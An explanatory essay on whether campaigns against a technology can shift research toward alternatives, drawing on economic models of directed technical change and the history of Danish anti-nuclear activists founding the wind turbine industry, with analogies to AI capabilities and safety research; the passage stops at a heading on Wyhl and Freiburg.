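# Can a public campaign against a technology shift research and investment toward alternatives? Nuclear power, renewable energy and AI

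## What it means to redirect a technology

Redirecting a technology means changing which of several competing technologies people study, pay for and use. Economists distinguish the direction of research, which is how effort is divided among competing technologies, from the total amount of research. A country can spend the same sum every year but move it from reactors to wind turbines. Governments redirect technologies with budgets, taxes and laws. It is less clear whether a public campaign can do so by opposing one technology until money and researchers go to another. The usual historical case is nuclear power, because some of its opponents also promoted wind and solar power. Opponents of the race to build more powerful artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same question.

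The best-known argument that society can redirect technology appears on one slide of *Power and Progress*, a set of slides by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson for their 2023 book of that name. They argue that "societal mobilization and government policy" can do it. Their evidence is a chart comparing the cost of renewable electricity from the 1980s to 2021 with the range of fossil fuel costs. Renewable costs have kept falling since. By 2025 solar panels cost 89% less than in 2010 and onshore wind 71% less, according to North American Clean Energy's *USD 480 Billion Fossil-Fuel Costs Avoided by Renewable Energy Boom in 2025*.

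The chart establishes that renewable power became cheap, which is a long way from establishing why. Neither mobilization nor policy appears on it, and neither does the anti-nuclear movement. Other causes are easy to name. North American Clean Energy mentions a massive expansion of manufacturing, especially in China, and governments had their own reasons to pay for energy research after the oil crises of the 1970s. In a published excerpt from the book, Acemoglu and Johnson, in *It’s time to rechart the course of technology*, treat energy as a precedent for AI. They credit both a new public narrative and government incentives, without dividing the credit between them. (The reviewer in Noahpinion's *Book review* doubts that innovation needs steering away from automation at all, but that is a dispute about the goal.)

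### The anti-nuclear movement and the three accidents

The anti-nuclear movement grew out of local protests against power stations. Protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, in the early 1960s, and the German movement began with opposition to a plant at Wyhl. In *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, traces larger organisations such as Friends of the Earth in the United States and the Green Party in Germany to these local protests.

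Three accidents then alarmed a much wider public. Part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in 1986 and spread radioactive fallout across Europe. In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns and hydrogen explosions at Fukushima in Japan. The accidents make it harder to judge the movement's influence. Italians voted against nuclear power the year after Chernobyl, and Angela Merkel's government in Germany decided to abandon it after Fukushima, amid large protests. It is unclear whether the accidents would have been enough to bring about either decision without an organised movement already in place.

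### Four outcomes

Someone who holds that the movement "worked" may have any of four outcomes in mind:

- People use less of the opposed technology. Italy closed all four of its nuclear plants by 1990, and Germany closed its last ones in April 2023.
- Researchers do less work on it. Nuclear power's share of public energy research in the member countries of the International Energy Agency (IEA) has fallen from 60% in the 1970s to 20%, according to the agency's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026*.
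- Researchers do more work on an alternative, a technology that can meet at least part of the same need. Countries that invested early in wind power now specialise most in wind patents.
- The activity moves to another place or firm, or a harmful substitute takes over. This is displacement. Coal plants supplied some of the electricity that German reactors no longer produced.

These outcomes can occur separately. The United States almost stopped building reactors after the 1970s but still gets about 20% of its electricity from nuclear power. Research can also continue after use ends. Germany and Italy have closed their reactors, but nuclear research, including a contribution to the ITER fusion project, is the largest item in the energy research that the European Union funds from its own budget.

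A falling share of research spending can also mislead, since it may only mean that other fields grew. But spending on nuclear research probably did shrink. Public spending on energy research in IEA countries is only somewhat above its 1980 peak in real terms, so nuclear's fifth of today's total is less money than its much larger share in 1980. For this to count as redirection toward wind and solar, research on them must also have grown, and the campaign must have caused some of that growth.

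### Measuring research and use

Public research budgets provide the longest record. The IEA asks its members every year what they spend on each technology, and the series in its *Energy Technology RD&D Budgets* (2026) starts in 1974. Protesters had defeated the Bodega Bay plant a decade earlier and the first oil crisis began in 1973, so the data include almost no earlier period to compare with the years of protest. The figures mostly cover grants. At a workshop, *Showcasing the importance of timely RD&D data for energy innovation* (2025), IEA staff listed research loans, equity funds and some ministries' grant programmes among the gaps, and three of the 32 members had sent no data in recent years. Revisions can also be large. The European Union's figure for 2023 rose from $2.9 billion to $9.2 billion when the agency added fusion and hydrogen funding and some late awards. The nuclear category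 also includes fusion, which the protesters at Wyhl were not opposing.

Companies spent over $160 billion on energy research in 2024, roughly three times the $55 billion that governments spent, but outsiders know much less about corporate research. Annual accounts usually give one research total for the whole company. Where the IEA has nothing better, it divides that total among technologies in proportion to revenue. This method is poor at detecting a change of direction. If an oil company began to study wind turbines while still earning all its revenue from oil, the method would count all its research as oil research. The estimates also leave out unlisted companies.

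Patents are closer to the results of research. The IEA counts inventions with patent applications in at least two countries (international patent families), which excludes many inventions of little commercial promise. By this count, patents in low-emissions energy have risen by about 79% since 2010, while fossil fuel patents have declined. However, "low-emissions" includes nuclear power, so the rise is not evidence of a shift from nuclear to renewables. Patent counts also lag events by two or three years, don't show which inventions will matter, and omit work that companies keep secret or publish without patenting. This omission would be serious for AI, where much of the work is published in papers or kept secret.

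Data on start-ups and their venture capital can reveal ideas that established companies neglect. More than 320 energy start-ups raised their first funding in 2025. But investment can also fall for reasons that have little to do with the field itself. Venture capital for energy fell for a third year in 2025, to $27 billion, and IEA's *Energy innovation enters security-focused phase as batteries dominate patent landscape* (2026) attributes this partly to competition from AI companies, which took almost 30% of all venture capital that year. The agency's data don't help with the movement's early decades, because they include only start-ups founded since 1990.

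Installed capacity is the maximum output of the power stations a country has built. It measures the technology in place but is a poor measure of research, since a country can install turbines designed elsewhere. It also doesn't measure how much the stations run. According to AI Impacts, American reactors produce about 90% of their maximum over a year and French ones about 70%, because the French adjust output to demand. Wind and solar plants depend on the weather and usually produce a much smaller share of their maximum, so a gigawatt of solar panels does not replace a gigawatt of nuclear capacity. To find displacement, an analyst has to look beyond the technology itself, at coal plants, imports and construction abroad.

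### The counterfactual

Suppose all the measures showed that research on wind power rose after a wave of protest. It might have risen anyway, because oil was expensive or engineers had better materials. The campaign would deserve credit only for the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Economists call the latter the counterfactual, and it cannot be observed.

Difference-in-differences is a common method for estimating the gap. It compares the change in a group that the event affected with the change in a similar group that it did not affect. Take two invented countries. In Northland, inventors file 40 wind patents a year before a large anti-nuclear campaign and 100 a year ten years later. Southland has no campaign, and its count goes from 20 to 50 over the same period. Southland's increase stands in for everything that would have happened in Northland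 anyway:

(100 − 40) − (50 − 20) = 30 patents a year

On this estimate Northland would have reached 70 patents without the campaign, and the campaign added 30.

This answer assumes that, without the campaign, both countries would have added the same number of patents. It is just as reasonable to assume that their patents would have grown at the same rate. Patents rose 2.5-fold in both countries, so under that assumption Northland would have had 100 patents without the campaign, and the campaign's effect would be zero. A careful study therefore looks at many years before the event to check whether the two groups were moving together, and whether they were adding similar numbers or growing at similar rates.

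Comparing real countries is harder still. France had significant protests that achieved much less than Germany's, but its government also responded to the 1973 oil crisis with a huge programme of reactors, so the same oil shock pushed the two countries in different directions. A simple comparison could credit German protesters with a difference that the French government had caused. The opposite error would occur if German demand for turbines drew French inventors into wind power, because France would no longer be an unaffected group and the method would understate the German campaign's effect. The effect of Fukushima is even harder to measure this way, because people in every country with reactors saw the same pictures.

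### Capabilities research, safety research and who pays

In the AI case, campaigners oppose capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more. One possible alternative is safety research, which aims to make them reliable, understandable and controllable. The two are harder to tell apart than a reactor and a wind turbine, and people disagree about whether AI research can be redirected at all. Existing comparisons between AI and nuclear history mostly concern subjects other than the campaign against nuclear power stations. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and sorts them into four areas: the early development of the technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation.

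The money also comes from different sources. Governments paid for a great deal of nuclear research. IEA members spent 0.1% of their GDP on energy research in 1980, much of it on nuclear. Large companies pay for most of the computing behind frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Chang (2026) reported in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect capital spending of more than $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, found that the four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, put the year's total for five companies at up to $828 billion.

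These sums pay for data centres and chips that serve customers as well as researchers, so comparing them with the $55 billion that governments spend on energy research exaggerates the contrast. Even so, it seems safe to conclude that governments control a smaller share of the money behind AI than they did of the money behind nuclear research in 1980. A campaign that persuaded parliaments to rewrite their research budgets could have affected a large part of nuclear research then, but would leave most of the money behind AI where it is now.

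### Routes open to a campaign

A campaign can block the construction of a power station or data centre. It can help create a replacement, as opponents of nuclear power in Denmark and Germany did with wind and solar. It can press for laws, bring lawsuits, try to change what scientists are willing to work on, or persuade investors to withdraw their capital, which is called divestment when done on principle. Acemoglu and Johnson want investors to judge companies by the direction of their technology, and hope that a new narrative will influence young people who want to work in the industry. They also argue that governments can redirect technology without blocking anything, by encouraging the technologies they prefer.

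A campaign can act on research, investment or the use of a technology. Scientists who refuse to work on the technology affect research directly, although others may take their place. Investors can sell their shares, but someone else must buy them. Blocking construction or banning the technology limits its use. This changes research only if companies come to expect fewer sales of that technology, or more sales of an alternative, and shift their research in response.

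## How costs, markets and past research steer innovation

When companies turn away from a technology that the public opposes, they choose what to work on instead based on how much each alternative would earn them. Economists call the theory of this choice directed technical change. Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, traces it to John Hicks, who argued in 1932 that when something becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. In later models, companies and scientists compare the profits they expect from improving different technologies.

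A company may have to choose between improving an advanced technology and improving a backward one with similar uses. The backward technology's product is usually more expensive, so each extra unit made with better machines sells for more. This price effect favours improving the backward technology. The advanced technology usually has more users, so an improved machine sells in larger numbers. This market-size effect favours improving the advanced technology. Existing knowledge also favours the advanced technology, because researchers start from the best machine so far, and a 10% improvement adds more to a good machine than to a poor one.

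The balance depends on how easily users can replace one technology with the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, ε. If ε is 3 and wind power becomes 10% cheaper relative to coal power, the use of wind relative to coal rises by 37% and relative spending rises by 23%. If ε is only 0.5, relative use rises by 5% and relative spending falls by 5%. When ε is above 1, the two technologies are substitutes, and progress in one enlarges its market. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022) show in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* that researchers in these models follow the larger revenue. With substitutes, they therefore tend to choose the technology that is already ahead.

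The result is path dependence, the tendency of research to continue where knowledge is already extensive and markets are large. Nuclear power is one example. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, recounts that after the Second World War heavy-water reactors had lower running costs than light-water reactors and were probably safer. But the developers of nuclear submarines chose light water, private companies followed, and other designs fell behind everywhere except Canada.

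### The clean and dirty model

The standard model for energy comes from Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*. Their economy makes one final good, Y, from a clean input, Yc, and a dirty input, Yd:

Y = [Yc^((ε−1)/ε) + Yd^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

Workers and machines produce each input:

Yj = Lj^(1−α) × ∫ Aji^(1−α) xji^α di

Here j stands for c or d, Lj is the labour in that sector, xji is the number of machines of type i, and Aji is their quality. The paper sets α, roughly the share of national income spent on machines, at one third. The average quality of a sector's machines, Ac or Ad, measures how advanced its technology is.

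At the start of each period every scientist chooses clean or dirty research. With probability ηc or ηd the scientist succeeds, improves one machine by a fixed percentage and has a monopoly on it for one period. Later scientists build on the improved machine. The number of scientists is fixed, so each one who joins clean research leaves dirty research. They compare the expected profits, Πc and Πd:

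Πc/Πd = (ηc/ηd) × (pc/pd)^(1/(1−α)) × (Lc/Ld) × (Ac/Ad)

The first term is the relative chance of success, and the others are the price effect, the market-size effect and the effect of existing knowledge. When the ratio is above 1, clean research pays better.

This ratio does not include environmental damage, because the scientists do not pay for it. The mathematics would be the same if "dirty" meant any technology that people oppose and "clean" meant any alternative. Nuclear power can therefore be treated as the "dirty" technology here, even though economists who study energy usually count it as clean.

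### A worked example

Prices and employment themselves depend on how advanced the two technologies are. If research in both is equally likely to succeed, and we ignore the effect of the current period's research, the ratio simplifies to:

Πc/Πd = (Ac/Ad)^((1−α)(ε−1))

Take ε = 3 and α = 1/3, values that Acemoglu and colleagues use themselves. The exponent is then 2/3 × 2 = 4/3.

| | Clean technology half as advanced | Clean technology a quarter as advanced |
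|---|---|---|
| Price effect | 2 | 4 |
| Market-size effect | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Effect of existing knowledge | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Relative profit (the three multiplied) | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Research subsidy needed to draw level | about 150% | about 535% |

In this example, the price effect exactly cancels the effect of existing knowledge, so the small market for clean technology is what holds clean research back. The subsidy is paid on top of the profits from clean research. A scientist who would earn 40 from clean research and 100 from dirty research needs an extra 60, a subsidy of 150% of the clean profits. If the clean technology's level is halved again, the required subsidy more than triples.

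The published formula gives slightly higher figures because it includes the current period's research. If every scientist stays in dirty research, the dirty technology pulls further ahead during that period, and the subsidy has to make up for that too. With the five-year periods and 2% annual growth that Acemoglu and colleagues use, the subsidies come to about 160% and 555%.

A much smaller subsidy would not move any scientists to clean research in this model. For example, a 100% subsidy would raise the relative profit of clean research from 0.40 to 0.79, but every scientist would still choose dirty research.

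### Why a temporary push can be enough

A subsidy that attracts the scientists can be temporary. While it lasts, only the clean technology improves. If it improves by 2% a year, a clean technology that started half as advanced as the dirty one catches up in about 35 years. The subsidy can shrink as the gap narrows, and 47% is enough once the clean technology reaches three quarters of the dirty one's level. After the clean technology overtakes the dirty one, clean research is more profitable even without a subsidy.

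Ending the use of the dirty technology is harder than shifting research away from it. Better clean technology draws users away from the dirty input, but it also makes the whole economy richer, which raises demand for both inputs. The first effect is strong enough to stop dirty production from growing only if ε is at least 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 here. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, scientists switch to clean research and stay there, but dirty production keeps growing unless the government intervenes permanently.

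Most estimates for energy are above this threshold. Dugoua and Moscona (2025), in *The Economics of Climate Innovation*, cite a study of 26 countries that estimates the elasticity between clean and dirty energy at 2 to 3, and Dechezleprêtre and Hémous list two studies that find an elasticity above 3 in electricity production. Jo and Miftakhova (2024), also discussed by Dugoua and Moscona, argue that the elasticity rises as clean energy gains a larger share. Wind turbines, for example, were probably a poorer substitute for a reactor in the 1970s than they are now. If the elasticity does rise in this way, a temporary push is least reliable early on, when the alternative most needs it.

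Even when clean inputs are good substitutes for dirty ones, production shifts to them more slowly than research does. In one simulation with an elasticity of substitution (ε) of 3, Acemoglu and colleagues find it best to move all research to clean technology immediately, but clean inputs still take over 100 years to reach 90% of production. With ε = 10, they take 30 years.

The alternative also has to replace the opposed technology. Acemoglu and colleagues considered another version of the model, in which scientists either make machines more productive or make the same machines pollute less. Research subsidies could still prevent disaster, but they had to be permanent and slowed growth. Safety research that makes existing kinds of AI systems more reliable may be closer to this version, depending on how far it can replace capabilities research.

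Delay makes the switch to clean technology slower and more expensive because the dirty technology keeps improving. If the government in the worked example waits ten years, the clean technology falls from 50% of the dirty one's level to 41%. The subsidy needed rises from about 150% to nearly 230%, and catching up takes 45 years instead of 35. Growth is also slower during the transition because scientists are improving the less productive technology. By the paper's formula, an increase in output that would take five years with dirty research takes 15 years if the clean technology starts half as advanced, and 25 years if it starts a quarter as advanced. In one simulation, the total loss from a ten-year delay, including environmental damage, is equivalent to losing 8.5% of consumption in every period. That estimate assumes that the clean and dirty technologies are very close substitutes (ε =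 10) and gives the future almost the same weight as the present.

### Penalising one technology can help a third

Campaigners can rarely pay research subsidies, but they can make the opposed technology more expensive through delays, legal costs and stricter rules. In the model, this would work much like a tax. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous show that a tax at rate t on the dirty input multiplies the relative profit of clean research by (1 + t)^ε. With ε = 3, a 36% tax is enough to make clean research as profitable as dirty research when the clean technology is half as advanced, and an 85% tax is enough when it is a quarter as advanced. These rates are much lower than the subsidies because the tax affects every sale, but the tax also costs users more. Acemoglu and colleagues favour combining a tax with a research subsidy. In one of their simulations, the initial carbon tax had to be 40 times higher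 without the subsidy.

With only two technologies, scientists who leave one must join the other. Suppose instead there are three, with an elasticity of 3 between each pair. The opposed technology has a quality of 100, the alternative that campaigners want has 50, and a third that they like no better than the opposed one has 90. Research on the alternative earns 40% as much as research on the opposed technology, and research on the third earns 87% as much. A 36% tax on the opposed technology lowers what its research earns to the level of the alternative. But the scientists move to the third technology, where they earn more than twice as much as in either of the others. A subsidy of a little over 150% for the alternative would have brought them to it directly.

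This seems to me the most important implication of the theory for campaigns.

 Opposition alone sends research to whichever remaining technology pays best, and in the 1970s the most advanced rivals of nuclear power burned fossil fuels.

American shale gas shows that a third technology can draw research away from an alternative. New drilling methods raised shale gas production twelvefold between 2007 and 2018. Dugoua and Moscona report that Acemoglu and co-authors (2023) found a decline in clean energy patents as a result, and calculated that this would raise American emissions in the long run, even though gas emits less carbon than coal. No campaign against another technology caused the boom, so the case supports only the second half of the argument, that a cheap rival can take research from the alternative.

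### Evidence from patents

Inventors respond to prices. David Popp (2002) studied American patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that higher energy prices led to more patents for energy-saving technology. Dugoua and Moscona add that the existing stock of knowledge also mattered in Popp's results. Acemoglu and colleagues recount that innovation made air conditioners cheaper while energy prices were stable, and more efficient after oil prices rose.

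The closest test of the model concerns cars. Philippe Aghion and co-authors (2016) sorted car patents into clean and dirty ones and calculated a fuel price for each company, giving more weight to countries where it filed more patents. In Dugoua and Moscona's summary, higher fuel prices led to more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. Companies also tended to stick with the technology they already knew, as path dependence implies. A simulation suggested that fuel prices 20% higher would have been needed for clean knowledge to overtake dirty knowledge by the 2020s. A larger stock of clean knowledge had no discernible effect on dirty patents, which fits the theory less well.

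Market size also affects innovation, especially the size of the domestic market. Dugoua and Moscona cite a study of wind power in which domestic demand affected innovation about ten times as much as foreign demand. That would favour countries whose own citizens and governments created a market for turbines. They also cite Gregory Nemet's argument (2009) that growing demand for wind power produced only incremental improvements, so a rise in patents may exaggerate the progress.

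It is less clear that individual inventors change direction. In *Induced innovation, inventors, and the energy transition*, Dugoua and Gerarden (2025) followed individual inventors and found that those already working on clean electricity accounted for most of the response to higher gas prices. Their 2023 working paper covers 873,256 energy inventors. On average, 30% of those active at any time patented only in clean energy, 60% only in technologies that burn fuel (including biomass and waste), and 10% in both.

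Gas is expensive to transport, so its price varies between countries. Dugoua and Gerarden used this variation to estimate how gas prices affect clean invention. When gas became 10% more expensive, the average clean inventor produced about 5% more clean inventions. Using only the fall in North American prices after the shale boom, they estimated 3% to 5%, which makes it less likely that progress in clean energy was affecting the gas price.

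They then calculated the effect of a lasting 54% rise in gas prices, equivalent to charging $51 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Over ten years, clean patenting would increase by 26%. Inventors already in clean energy would produce 71% of the additional patents, people new to patenting 23%, and inventors from fuel-burning technologies only 6.5%. The estimated share from people outside energy was close to zero.

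A campaign may therefore get little response if few people work on the alternative yet. Training newcomers could matter more than persuading established engineers to switch, especially since newcomers normally produce about half of clean patents. Ten years is also a short time, since a student who chooses wind power today may need most of it to become productive.

Together, these studies make it plausible that higher costs for nuclear power affected research on its rivals, but they do not measure a shift from nuclear power to wind or solar. The patent counts from the IEA and from Dugoua and Gerarden both group nuclear power with renewables, so they would not show an engineer moving from reactors to wind turbines. The car studies cannot show such a shift either.

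Acemoglu suggests that researchers may also prefer a field for reasons other than profit, because their colleagues find it exciting or because it builds a reputation. His example is AI, where many researchers especially value algorithms that match human performance. Taxes and subsidies may have less effect on researchers with these motives, though a change in what their colleagues admire might have more.

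### Is the outcome all or nothing?

In the 2012 model, a push either redirects all research or fails. Donald (2025), in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, argues that this result depends on the unrealistic assumption that clean technology research doesn't build on knowledge from dirty technology. Tesla's engineers, for example, built their first prototype by removing the engine from a petrol car and putting batteries in its place. The inventors of the modern solar cell at Bell Labs also built on earlier semiconductor research on silicon.

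Such borrowing helps the technology that is behind, which counteracts the advantage that market size gives the one that is ahead. Donald estimated the borrowing from citations between American patents and found it strong enough to prevent permanent lock-in in both transport and electricity, so smaller policies can have some effect, though the change is slow. Donald simulated a carbon price of $51 a tonne together with a 30% tax credit for clean innovation. These policies eventually raised the quality of clean technology relative to dirty by 92% in transport and 99% in electricity, but half of the increase took 83 years in transport and 97 years in electricity. Without borrowing, the same policies redirected research only in electricity, where clean technology was less far behind.

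The model with borrowing also fits recent history better. It reproduces clean technology's growing market share in the 2010s, while the model without borrowing predicts that dirty technology would have become more entrenched. But patent citations are an imperfect measure of borrowed knowledge. Dugoua and Moscona point to evidence that citations circulate among a small set of firms and often reflect business partnerships. The exact half-lives deserve little confidence, but the general point about borrowing seems sound, since Tesla and Bell Labs plainly built on existing knowledge.

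Donald's results suggest that even a campaign's modest success could influence research, but the full effect could take longer than the campaigners' lifetimes. Stopping research on the opposed technology could also deprive the alternative of useful knowledge.

Expectations may also matter. According to Dugoua and Moscona, Smulders and Zhou (2025) show that when clean and dirty technologies are close substitutes, beliefs about which will win can decide the outcome. Companies that expect an alternative to remain small invest too little in it for it to grow. A campaign could then affect research by convincing companies that the alternative can grow, even before any law changes.

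### Regulation when the alternative may also be harmful

The discussion so far has assumed that the alternative is harmless. Gans drops that assumption in a model prompted by the debate about AI. In the model, scientists can work on either of two technologies, A and B. Each may turn out to be harmful, and people can find out only by using it. Left to themselves, more than half of the scientists choose whichever technology is ahead.

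Suppose each successful round of research adds 10 to a technology's value, and the harm, if there is any, subtracts 15. A harmful technology is not worth using after one success, but after two its benefits of 20 exceed the harm. A regulator who learns that technology A is harmful therefore has two options: develop technology B in the hope that it is safe, or improve A until its benefits exceed its harm. Gans finds that if only A has advanced so far, and the chance that B is also harmful is above (15 − 10)/15, or one third, the regulator should put more than half of the scientists on A, which Gans calls doubling down.

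Gans also finds that banning research on A does worse than banning its use. Both bans send all the scientists to B, whose safety is unknown, but a research ban also leaves the existing, harmful version of A in use. A tax on the known harm does at least as well as a ban on use, because people can still adopt A if it improves enough to be worth the tax. Making users liable for harm after it occurs often does better still. Users of B must then consider that they too may have to pay, whereas the tax applies only to a technology already known to be harmful.

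These rankings depend on the size of the harm. Gans assumes that it is never more than twice the gain from one successful round of research, so two successes always make up for it. That may be reasonable for many kinds of pollution or accident, but not for the extinction that some opponents of advanced AI fear, which no improvement could outweigh and after which nobody could be held liable. Scientists in the model can also change fields freely, while the inventors Dugoua and Gerarden studied rarely change. The objection to banning only research does not depend on either assumption, because a halt to AI capabilities research would leave already released systems in use.

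## How opponents of nuclear power in Denmark and Germany promoted wind and solar

Dugoua and Gerarden found that when gas prices rise, most of the extra clean inventions come from people who already work on clean energy. In the early 1970s, few people in Denmark and West Germany worked on wind or solar power. Some opponents of nuclear power began to do this work themselves, and others helped change the market for those who did. The two countries are the strongest cases for the claim that a protest movement can help create a rival industry.

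### The Danish campaign

In 1970 Denmark got about 88% of its energy from imported oil. In December 1973, after the first oil crisis had begun, the electricity company Elsam presented plans for nuclear power stations, which the minister of education could license without asking parliament. A group of young Christians had already decided in the summer of 1973 to campaign against nuclear power. Meyer (2019) recounts in *Denmark Short Country Report* how environmentalists and peace groups joined them to form the Organisation for Nuclear Information, known by its Danish initials, OOA. The founders chose a neutral name to appeal to a broad public.

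At its first press conference, on 31 January 1974, OOA demanded a three-year delay so that the government could examine the problems of nuclear power, do more research on alternatives and draw up a long-term energy policy. It also wanted parliament to make the decision, after a publicly funded debate between supporters and critics. It got much of this within months. Parliament took over the decision and postponed it in May 1974, and in June the government set up a committee to pay for public meetings on energy.

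The campaigners' interest in alternatives was partly tactical. Buns (2017), on the Environment & Society Portal, reports that the Danish campaign OOA criticised the protesters at Wyhl in Germany for not proposing other sources of energy. In 1975 a student, Anne Lund, designed OOA's badge, a smiling sun with the words "Nuclear power? No thanks". According to *Blowing in the wind*, a history of Danish wind power, independent researchers also worked with OOA on an alternative to the government's 1976 energy plan.

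The government put off licensing again in 1976, because the ruling Social Democrats disagreed among themselves and nobody had a solution for nuclear waste. In August 1978 about 50,000 people joined two marches from proposed reactor sites. In polls afterwards, 53% of Danes wanted a future without nuclear power and 32% favoured nuclear power, though these figures don't show whether the marches changed anyone's mind. On 29 March 1985, a year before the Chernobyl accident, parliament excluded nuclear power from Danish energy planning. Meyer attributes the decision to public opinion, changing positions within the parties and the unsolved problem of waste.

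After the vote, Denmark continued to burn fossil fuels, and wind met only 1.9% of its electricity consumption in 1990. But by 1985 the country already had a wind turbine industry, which people from the campaign had helped to start.

### Self-builders and the first commercial blades

On 1 and 2 February 1975, OOA activists met at a youth hostel near Bryrup in Jutland. They concluded that work on alternatives needed its own organisation, according to Winds of Change's *OOA (Organisation for information about Nuclear Power)*, part of a website on the early history of Danish wind power. Lars Albertsen, one of the activists, wanted a positive word for the alternatives and proposed *vedvarende energi*, "lasting energy". The new group was called the Organisation for Renewable Energy, or OVE.

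OVE began with a 33-page booklet in which Ole Terney, an early OOA activist, listed the addresses of people who were building or selling renewable energy equipment. From November 1976 OVE held meetings at which people who had built their own wind turbines compared results and described their failures. Some turbines had spun out of control. According to Winds of Change's *OVE (The Organisation for Sustainable Energy)*, no public authority could deal with this danger, so eight people formed a safety group at the February 1978 meeting. They published rules for small turbines in June 1979.

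The teachers at Tvind, a group of schools in west Jutland, wanted their own energy supply. They also wanted to show the public an alternative to nuclear power, since there were few to point to, according to Tvindkraft's *How it began*. In May 1975 they started building a wind turbine with a crew of volunteers, most of whom had never seen a welder. Winds of Change's *Tvind Turbine & Vestjydsk Energi Kontor* describes how the crew first made three fishing boats to learn to work with fibreglass. Engineers from Risø, the national nuclear research centre, advised on the blades, and a professor at the technical university in Copenhagen worked on the electrical system with his students. The turbine started in March 1978 with a rotor 54 metres across. It was the largest in the world at the time and was still running in 2021.

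Tvind's main contribution to the industry was a method of attaching blades. A long blade needs a very strong joint at the hub. The German engineer Ulrich Hütter had made one by running glass fibres down the length of the blade and wrapping them around the bolt holes at its root. Tvind's builders adopted his method and also used it for the 4.5-metre blades of a much smaller turbine. According to Tvindkraft's *A trailblazing windmill*, they lent the moulds to other builders.

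One borrower was Erik Grove-Nielsen, who had learned at OVE's meetings that self-builders always had trouble with blades. In 1977 he set up a company, Økær Vind Energi, in an old farm building, and later bought the mould for 2,500 kroner (about $400). He tells the story in Winds of Change's *Økær Vind Energi 1977*. He sold only four sets of the Tvind blades, and by January 1978 he had no orders. He drove from blacksmith to blacksmith trying to persuade them to build turbines, but none would. A month later Preben Maegaard, who became OVE's first chairman that year, asked him for five-metre blades for a group of four local people.

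In September 1978 two turbines with the new blades ran out of control and destroyed themselves within two weeks of each other. Grove-Nielsen stopped production and soon could not pay his bills. He asked Albertsen at OVE for help. Albertsen contacted a professor on the board of a private innovation foundation, and a week later a cheque for 50,000 kroner arrived. Grove-Nielsen used it to develop an automatic brake. A spring held the tip of each blade in place, and if the rotor turned too fast, centrifugal force pushed the tip outward and twisted it across the direction of motion, which slowed the rotor. He took the idea from the Gedser turbine, which a Danish utility had put up in 1957. According to *Wind Power*, a short account of the Danish industry, it ran for ten years without serious technical problems but was uneconomic.

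The machinist Karl Erik Jørgensen and a young designer, Henrik Stiesdal, used these blades on their own turbine. In 1979 Jørgensen licensed the design to Vestas, a manufacturer of farm equipment and cranes. Økær supplied blades to Vestas and two other new turbine makers, Nordtank and Bonus, in 1980, and to Aloys Wobben, the founder of the German company Enercon, in 1981.

*An overview of the history of wind turbine development* (Gipe and Möllerström, 2022) concludes that today's commercial turbines descend from these small Danish machines. Most of the large prototypes that governments paid for in the same years failed. Germany's Growian, a three-megawatt turbine with a 100-metre rotor, cost nearly twice the estimate and ran for only 420 hours. Builders of small turbines could find a fault, correct it and sell a slightly larger model the next year.

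Much of this history comes from participants, who may overstate their own importance, but the dates of Økær's deliveries make the link from Tvind to Vestas fairly secure. It is less certain that Denmark would have had no wind industry without the campaign. Christian Riisager, a carpenter, connected his own turbine to the grid in 1975. By 1979 he had built three quarters of the 24 turbines operating in the country, and he based his design on Gedser rather than Tvind. Gipe and Möllerström consider his design a dead end, because its rotor and steering were difficult to scale up. But before Økær made its first blade, Riisager had shown that a small workshop could sell turbines.

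Both men also drew on an older tradition of wind power. In 1918, 120 wind-powered plants supplied 3% of Denmark's electricity. In terms of directed technical change models, the self-builders started from a stock of existing knowledge that utilities had stopped using.

### Risø and the Danish state

The Danish state opened Risø in 1958 to do nuclear research. In 1960 the centre received 40% of Denmark's spending on technological research centres. In the 1970s its researchers defended nuclear power against OOA in the newspapers, while some of their colleagues helped the builders at Tvind.

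In 1978 a government research programme paid for a test station for small wind turbines at the Risø research centre. According to the Technical University of Denmark's page *Risø*, the centre's nuclear power research ended within a few years of the political debate that followed the oil crisis, and its focus shifted to alternatives such as wind. This is the closest either country came to moving research directly from nuclear power to wind. But the campaign did not stop a successful reactor programme. Risø had abandoned its own reactor design in 1963, a decade before OOA existed, because Danish utilities did not want to buy it.

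From August 1979 the state paid 30% of the price of a new turbine if the test station had approved the model. The station's engineers had little information to work from, so they used wind pressure measurements from the 1930s, applied what they knew about vibration and added a large margin of safety. Peter Hjuler Jensen, who joined the station in 1979, says in DTU Wind Energy (2019), an anniversary book by the department that grew out of the station, that the early turbines were probably five to ten times stronger than they needed to be, but that they lasted.

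Stiesdal, who later became chief technology officer of Siemens Wind Power, says in the same book that the approval system let the industry grow without too many setbacks, and that it gave Danish firms an advantage abroad over competitors from countries without one. An anniversary book is likely to be biased in favour of its publisher, but Stiesdal had been a member of OVE's safety group and knew what the turbines were like before the approval system existed.

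Turbine owners provided another check on quality by founding an association in May 1978, which began to collect figures on output and breakdowns. Some manufacturers wanted the test station to keep their technical problems secret, but its results stayed public after politicians became involved. Every firm could therefore learn from the others' failures, much as the self-builders had done at OVE's meetings.

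The state lowered its grant to 20%, then 10%, and ended it in 1986. The grant looks like the temporary push in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, but the state kept supporting wind power after the grant ended. In the 1990s, for example, it subsidised the replacement of old turbines with larger ones. Its support was also uneven. When Grove-Nielsen applied for a cheap state loan to build a proper factory, officials took a year to answer and then refused because they saw no future in wind power.

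### Wyhl, Freiburg and the Greens

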